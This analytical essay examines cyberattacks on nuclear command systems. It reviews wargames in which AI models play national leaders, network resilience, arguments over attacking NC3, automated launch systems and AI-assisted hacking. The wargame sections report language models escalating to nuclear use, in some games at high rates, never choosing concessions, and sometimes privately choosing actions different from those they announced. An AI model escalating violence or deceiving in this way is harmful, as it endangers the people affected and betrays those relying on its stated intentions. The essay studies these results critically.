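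Each country chose from 27 actions, which the researchers scored from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use. They ran ten simulations per model from each of three starting points: no initial incident, a cyberattack by one country on another, and an invasion. The table gives the average escalation scores.

| Model | No initial incident | Cyberattack | Invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 11.8 | 11.8 |
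| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 17.8 | 21.9 |
| Claude 2 | 4.8 | 3.4 | 6.7 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 4.4 | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4-Base | 19.1 | 17.6 | 20.0 |

Starting with an invasion raised the average score for all five models, while starting with a cyberattack raised it for only two. This loosely matches the human evidence that cyberattacks provoke less escalation than physical ones, but most of the differences are within the margin of error.

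The model mattered far more than the starting point. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat did so in about 0.1% to 0.2% of their actions, and GPT-4-Base in about 7%. In one case, GPT-3.5 ordered a full nuclear attack to remove the threat from a neighbor that had just acquired nuclear weapons. Rivera and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept and warn that different instructions could have made the models more or less aggressive.

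Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, tested newer models in longer contests. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more escalatory one to represent an accident.

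Claude crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, in a scenario about fear of a first strike, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated its move. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

GPT-5.2 changed most when a game had a deadline. It crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. A losing player who is running out of time has an obvious incentive to strike first, because waiting means defeat. But the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the story.

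These rates are higher than in the main experiment, where about 8% of teams used nuclear weapons in scenario 2, but the comparison is unfair because the human teams wrote one plan per scenario and never faced an opponent, while Payne's models had up to 40 turns in which to provoke each other. Payne also did not test what happens when one side gains a cyber weapon, so the study doesn't show whether having an exploit emboldens a side.

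### Where the escalation comes from

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suspect that models escalate because of the texts they learn from. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence requires it. The doubts officials express in private rarely appear in the training data.

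League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect that escalation by AI players comes from the way the games are set up. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game in which AI plays two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, in a border crisis. In the first version, both sides held nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, Red had extra tactical nuclear weapons, but both sides still backed down. Nuclear weapons were used only in the third version, when the researchers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

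The second version bears directly on whether new capabilities embolden players, and the extra weapons did not embolden them. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and do not name the model. Their players also wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a menu. League and Dawson acknowledge that they cannot tell which difference mattered and propose a few hundred runs with one fixed model to find out. Simulations in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, give another reason not to generalize from Payne's results. Nuclear use was usually limited, and most games ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining.

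### Why AI players cannot replace human ones

In *Human vs. Machine*, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same Taiwan game as the 48 human teams. GPT-3.5 matched the human frequencies on 16 of 21 possible actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9, so the more capable models were not better substitutes for human players by this measure. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing than people to let the AI weapon select targets, but all three models also more strongly preferred to hold fire unless fired upon.

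The larger problem was that the simulated players were too alike. Lamparth and colleagues asked each model to write a discussion among six team members, who made short statements and rarely disagreed. Describing every member as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the team's choices. In Schneider's human games, an aggressive leader could change the whole result or be overruled by the team. A simulation without these differences cannot show how a cabinet restrains a reckless member or gives in to one.

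Running a model thousands of times does not correct systematic errors. League and Dawson compare it to repeatedly weighing meat with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a precise but wrong answer. Models can also reproduce history instead of responding to the game. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened earlier.

Panda and Reddie conclude that games between models provide data about models, not about the people who would fight a nuclear war. They see better uses for AI in writing scenarios, helping players think through an enemy's reply and analyzing transcripts. League and Dawson reply that the behavior of models is worth studying in its own right, because future leaders will probably decide with AI advice. Both positions can be right, but neither implies that AI players reliably show how human leaders would respond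 to a hacked NC3 system.

### Wargames as evidence

Games with human players also have serious weaknesses. League and Dawson complain that most games presented as analytic have too few runs, too few controls and no proper test of statistical significance. Researchers cannot fully control how players' backgrounds and moods vary. Games also encourage action, because people who have given up a day to play want to do something, whereas a real government may prefer to wait.

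Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider answered criticism of this kind in *Wargaming for International Relations Research* (2022). They argue that wargames are useful where ordinary evidence is scarce, as it is for attacks on NC3. A game can require a group of people with relevant experience to argue and commit to a decision, which is closer to how governments work than a survey that questions people individually. The article treats recruitment, bias and generalization as problems that researchers must design around, and it recommends archives of old games as another source of evidence.

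This is a good defense of using games, though it comes partly from someone whose research depends on them, and realism alone does not make a result reliable. The Naval War College games had senior players and enemies who attacked, but so much changed between games that Schneider could not identify the cause of the restraint. The main experiment had no live opponent, but it did use random assignment. A bias toward action, or a menu that suggests attacking NC3, would affect all four groups. It could therefore inflate the overall number of attacks, but it would not explain why only teams with an exploit used nuclear weapons. The difference between groups is therefore better evidence than any single percentage, which should not be read as a forecast of how often real governments would attack.

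## Network analysis and the case for and against attacking nuclear command systems

The damage a real exploit could do to an adversary's NC3 depends on how many parts of the system it could reach and whether the rest could work without them. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (spring 2026), Schneider argues that earlier writers on hacking and nuclear war neglected the structure of nuclear networks, and that this may explain why they contradicted one another. Some expected hacking to provoke preemptive attacks, while others found that cyber operations rarely made crises more violent.

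The article defines stability more broadly than the main experiment did. It treats anything that makes nuclear use more likely, including unintended use, as destabilizing. In deliberate escalation, a government uses nuclear weapons as part of its strategy. The United States planned to do this for much of the Cold War if Soviet forces were overrunning Western Europe. In inadvertent escalation, a government also chooses to use them, but only because a conventional war has had effects that neither side foresaw. For example, it may mistake a conventional attack for an attempt to disarm it. Accidental use happens without a government choosing it, perhaps because someone misunderstands an order or a safety mechanism fails.

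### What happens when a network loses a node

A network consists of nodes, such as sensors or command posts, and the links between them. A node with many links is a hub. Percolation theory, which Schneider borrows from network science, describes how many nodes or links a network can lose before it breaks into disconnected parts.

Suppose a state has seven command posts. In a hub network, six links connect a central post to each of the others. If the central post fails, the other six still work but cannot communicate with each other. In a mesh, the seven posts form a circle and each is linked to the two nearest posts on each side, for a total of 14 links. If any one post fails, the other six can still communicate. An attacker would have to disable at least four posts to isolate a survivor.

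The mesh needs more than twice as many links, so it costs more to build and guard. It is also harder to control because it has no central post that every order must pass through. Schneider therefore thinks a state can have good reasons to choose a centralized nuclear network even though it is more fragile.

Her example of a resilient network is the internet, which can lose a very large number of random nodes and keep working. A random failure in the seven-post hub network has a six in seven chance of hitting an outer post, which does little harm, but an attacker would aim for the center. If all seven posts in the mesh run the same software, one exploit might disable them all. Schneider therefore recommends varied equipment as well as more nodes.

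### Which network carries which danger

Schneider combines the number and size of the nodes with entanglement to produce four hypotheses.

| | A few large nodes with few pathways | Many small nodes with many pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Entangled networks | Highest chance of inadvertent nuclear use | Highest chance of accidental nuclear use |
| Separate networks | Highest chance of deliberate nuclear use | Most resilient to cyberattack, but least efficient and most expensive |

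If a few large nodes serve only nuclear forces, an attacker can be fairly sure what an attack would hit and how much it would disable, which makes a deliberate first strike more attractive. If those nodes also serve conventional forces, an enemy may attack them to win a conventional battle and damage NC3 in the process. With many small nodes that serve both kinds of forces, no single attack achieves much, but the network becomes so complicated that its operators may not understand how a fault in one part affects another.

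The table shows which danger is greatest for each kind of network, but not which network is the most dangerous overall. A state that spread out an entangled network might reduce the risk of inadvertent use but increase the risk of accidents, and the table does not show whether that trade would be worthwhile. The hypotheses also have not been tested directly, because the main experiment did not vary the structure of NC3.

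### Sensors, weapons and command posts

For most of the nuclear age, a few satellites provided warning of missile launches and did little else. Schneider explained on the Texas National Security Review podcast that these satellites were vulnerable, but attacking one would have been highly escalatory because everyone knew what they were for. Today far more sensors contribute to nuclear warning, and many also track ships, conventional forces or even the weather. An attacker would achieve little by blinding one of them, and would need many different exploits to blind many different sensors.

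The data from all these sensors, however, goes to a small number of processing centers, which are hubs. Schneider thinks that shutting one down would be difficult and that the effect would probably be brief, because such centers should have backups. A brief effect is useful mainly to an attacker who is ready to strike at once.

Weapons have become scarcer as sensors have multiplied. The United States and Russia have fewer bombers, missiles and submarines than they did in the Cold War, and some states have given up whole categories. Britain retired its last air-delivered nuclear bombs in 1998 and now depends on submarines alone, which makes it an even better example of a network with few pathways than Schneider suggests. She describes both Britain and France as relying on submarines and aircraft.

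A hidden flaw in a component that many weapons share could tempt whoever finds it to strike first, but Schneider considers such an attack extraordinarily difficult. She worries more about aircraft and ships that serve both nuclear and conventional missions. An enemy might attack one as an ordinary military target, or a crew on nuclear alert might mistake a malfunction for the start of a nuclear attack.

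States keep command posts few because letting many people order a launch would raise the risk of an unauthorized one. Losing these posts could disable the whole network. Schneider regards them as the hardest targets for a cyberattack and the ones whose vulnerability would most encourage deliberate nuclear use.

### Why false data worries Schneider most

In different places, the article describes attacks on command posts, weapons or data as the most dangerous. These judgments are compatible if "dangerous" sometimes refers only to the harm a successful attack would do and sometimes also to its chance of success. Disabling command posts would do the most direct harm, but corrupting the data that leaders and operators rely on is more feasible, so Schneider's conclusion ranks attacks on data first.

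On the podcast, Schneider illustrated the problem with her first job as an Air Force lieutenant in South Korea, where she watched a screen for signs of a North Korean attack. When an alarming track appeared, a more experienced colleague explained that only a few sensors were working at that hour and they tended to fail in a particular way, so she could disregard one part of the picture and trust the rest. With today's many sensors and complex algorithms, she thinks she would have to believe everything or nothing.

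Distrust alone does not cause a launch. In the main experiment, doubt mostly made players cautious, and Schneider's article acknowledges that people have so far been very cautious about false nuclear alarms. For her argument to work, a government that fears hacking must also put its forces on alert or predelegate launch authority, so that an operator has to interpret a strange reading quickly. The experiment offers mixed support for this step. Some vulnerable teams did plan to predelegate, but teams with only a vulnerability went on nuclear alert least often. No team had to decide whether a warning was false.

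*Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to the collection in which Schneider's article appeared, illustrates the danger of accident with an incident from the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. A bear climbing a fence at a base in Minnesota set off alarms across the region, and the wrong alarm sounded at an airfield in Wisconsin, signaling that war had begun. An officer recognized the mistake before nuclear-armed interceptors took off. The incident shows that a trivial fault can spread through a network and that a person with time to think can stop it.

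### From the defender's fear to the attacker's certainty

The article concludes that accidental and inadvertent use are perhaps more likely than deliberate use. But in her May 2026 podcast interview, Schneider said that "empirically it's deliberate escalation" that most often leads to war, because there are very few examples of wars that began by accident or inadvertence. She also thought that training could remove much of the risk of both.

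The history of how wars begin is a weak guide to how a nuclear weapon might go off, because one faulty message could conceivably cause a nuclear launch but rarely leads a government to start a war. The article is therefore right to take accidents seriously, even though none has led to nuclear war. For a government deciding whether to attack an adversary's NC3, though, deliberate escalation is the more relevant danger, because such an attack is itself a deliberate choice.

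This emphasis changes the paradox Schneider set out in 2019, in which dependence on digital systems gave both sides a reason to strike first. She still sees centralization as a source of danger, as she did when she warned about a single military cloud, but now mainly because centralized networks can make an attacker certain of success. She treats the defender's fear less as a motive for striking first and more as a reason for risky precautions such as predelegation.

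The revised theory fits the main experiment better than the original did, as expected, since the experiment helped change her mind. It also implies that a state can make attackers less certain by spreading out its network. But deterrence depends on the network an attacker believes it faces, so a state that adds backup links in secret may survive an attack without having discouraged it. Some players also planned to attack NC3 even when they had no exploit, so a more resilient network would not discourage everyone.

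### The case for keeping the option

The argument for being able to attack an adversary's NC3 starts from the possibility that deterrence fails. If a nuclear war were about to begin, keeping the launch order from reaching even one weapon could save a city. Lindsay points out that American forces and doctrine reflect a long commitment to counterforce, and that hacking could add to the military's other means of limiting damage.

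In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue more broadly that counterforce is becoming more practical, because accurate weapons have reduced the protection of hardened silos and better sensors have made mobile forces harder to hide. If so, an exploit might only have to delay a launch while other weapons destroyed the missiles, rather than disable the arsenal permanently. Their argument supports the feasibility of counterforce more directly than the wisdom of trying it in a crisis.

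Hacking NC3 also offers a way to weaken an enemy's nuclear forces without using nuclear weapons first. The introduction to the 2026 collection notes that an attacker might expect its victim to hesitate before answering a non-nuclear attack with nuclear weapons. It presents this hesitation as a danger because retaliation becomes less certain, but a government trying to prevent a nuclear strike could see it as an advantage.

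The expected damage from nuclear war is the probability of the war multiplied by the damage it would do. If the ability to attack NC3 halved the damage, it would be worth having only if it less than doubled the probability of war. If it reduced the damage by a tenth, it would do more harm than good once it raised the probability by more than about 11%. Nobody knows how much it would change either the damage or the probability. Supporters of attacking NC3 tend to imagine a war that is already certain, so the probability can't rise any further, while opponents tend to imagine a crisis that could still end peacefully. The case for attacking is much stronger in the first situation, but leaders may be unable to tell which one they are in.

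### The case against

Even holding the option to attack carries risks before a crisis. A state usually has to enter and study an adversary's systems in peacetime to have a working exploit in wartime. Lindsay warns that a target that discovers such an intrusion cannot easily tell intelligence gathering from preparation for an attack, so it may assume the latter in the next crisis.

In the main experiment, only teams with an exploit used nuclear weapons, which is another reason to worry about the attacker's own behavior. A capability that a government acquires to limit damage in a war could therefore make it more willing to start one. Lindsay lists overconfidence in counterforce among 21 ways hacking could lead to nuclear escalation, though he judges only four of them plausible without many extra assumptions.

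Entanglement, the use of the same command systems for conventional and nuclear forces, creates a different problem. James Acton, a nuclear policy expert at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued in 2018 that in a war between the United States and either China or Russia, both sides would have strong incentives to attack these shared systems. As the war went on, one side could badly degrade the other's nuclear command while trying only to win the conventional fight. Acton stressed that Chinese or Russian attacks on American systems could be as escalatory as American attacks on theirs, a possibility he thought scholars had largely ignored since the Cold War. The Nautilus Institute's *Communication Disruption Attacks on NC3* similarly criticizes the American military for fully expecting to attack enemy communications but not planning for the escalation that could follow.

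Some scholars whom Schneider cites argue that when civilian and military networks depend on each other, a state has more reason not to attack them. That restraint seems most likely in peacetime or a mild crisis, because once a conventional war has started, a shared system that helps the enemy fight is an obvious target.

### When the target automates its reply

A state that fears for its NC3 can make its weapons easier to launch. Besides predelegation, it might adopt launch on warning, which means firing before incoming missiles land. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law goes further. It allows a preemptive nuclear strike if a fatal attack on important strategic targets seems imminent, and orders an automatic and immediate strike if an attack endangers the country's nuclear command system. Nobody outside North Korea knows whether its forces could or would carry out that order, but an attacker would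 have to take the possibility seriously.

The Soviet Union built a partly automated nuclear launch system called Dead Hand, or Perimeter. If the system detected a nuclear attack on Soviet territory and could not reach the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-level official. A cyberattack that cut communications with the leadership would have met one of these conditions, and a false sign of a nuclear explosion might then have met the other.

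Automation may also be attractive for reasons unrelated to defense. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, tested whether it makes nuclear threats more effective. They surveyed more than 100 British members of Parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public about an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In every version, Russia threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO intervened. The versions differed in whether people or an automated system would control the launch.

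Members of the public were 13 percentage points more likely to believe the automated threat. Members of Parliament were nine points more likely to support backing down, although on average they did not find the automated threat more believable. Only about fifty politicians read each version, so chance could easily produce a nine-point gap, and the result for the public is more reliable. Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects modest. They also told respondents that the automated system existed, whereas a real government would have to persuade its adversary that it was not bluffing.

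The study did not involve hacking, so it cannot show that attacks on NC3 cause states to automate. But it suggests that a state considering automation to protect against hacking might see a second benefit in it, and might be slow to give it up after its fear of hacking had passed.

### Restraint and resilience

If attacks on NC3 are so risky, nuclear powers could agree not to attempt them. The Deep Cuts Commission's *"Hacking" Away at Risks Arising at the Cyber-Nuclear Nexus* (2022) proposes that the five nuclear powers recognized by treaty jointly acknowledge the danger and that rivals hold talks about how such attacks might escalate. But after the main experiment, Schneider and colleagues warned that policymakers would have to restrain themselves with no real way to check whether their adversaries did the same. Lindsay objects more bluntly to treaties on hacking in general, because hacking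 depends on deception and a promise not to deceive is good cover for deception.

A state does not need verification, however, to refrain from an attack that would leave it worse off. If having an exploit mainly makes a state more likely to start a reckless campaign, giving it up makes sense whatever the adversary does. Verification matters more to a government that believes the exploit would work and fears being the only one without it.

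Schneider mainly recommends that states make their own NC3 harder to disable, which they can do without trusting each other. The safest and most expensive approach is to build overlapping processing centers and command posts. A cheaper one is to keep a few and defend them heavily, but no government can prove in advance that those defenses will hold. Where control requires a small number of command posts, she suggests connecting them by several kinds of link. She also wants operators to have manual methods and to learn where their systems are vulnerable, so they do not mistake every fault for an attack.

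Following this advice requires someone to oversee the network as a whole. Schneider complains that the Pentagon checks the cybersecurity of each weapon but leaves it unclear who examines the connections between them. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, finds the same problem in the American program to modernize NC3. US Strategic Command leads the effort, but several other organizations share responsibility. The task is also large, since the Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, according to Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*.

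### AI, confidence and software flaws

Near the end of the podcast, Schneider raised a concern that is not in her article. She thinks companies are designing AI tools in a way that "imbues confidence". If an adversary corrupted the data behind such a tool, leaders might be certain of something false, which would be more dangerous than the confusion that made players in her games hesitate. She presented this as an idea for future research and has not yet tested it.

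Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the military AI program Project Maven, similarly argues that AI in intelligence and conventional systems could shape what leaders believe in a nuclear crisis without their knowing it, and that small errors could spread from one system to the next. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the agreement does not cover the information humans would use to make those decisions.

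In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3. By June 2026, Scharre and Depp's *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) cited work on using AI for NC3 cybersecurity, although they thought nuclear uses were a low priority for the Pentagon. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, from September 2026, warns that AI is being integrated into nuclear systems and that safeguards have not kept up.

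AI has become a practical tool for hackers. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI can now power every stage of a cyberattack*, reports that attackers have used it to identify security flaws, generate commands and carry out parts of intrusions. In December 2026, Konkel and DiMolfetta (2026), in *NATO cyberdefense spending rises 10X as AI threats grow, official says*, reported that hackers had used it in recent break-ins at American and Canadian systems. NATO's defenders are also using AI to find weaknesses in their own networks.

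None of these reported intrusions involved NC3, so any conclusion about nuclear command is an inference. AI that finds flaws in ordinary software may find them in military software too, but an attacker would still need access to closed, specialized networks, and Schneider and Lindsay both consider that access very difficult to get. It is also unclear whether attackers or defenders would gain more. If defenders repaired flaws faster, exploits would be less reliable, but a government that had one might feel more pressure to use it before it stopped working. The most worrying possibility is that leaders would trust an exploit more because an AI system had found it and predicted that it would work. The main experiment makes this plausible, since its players built ambitious plans around an exploit they knew only from a handout, but the experiment did not include an AI adviser.
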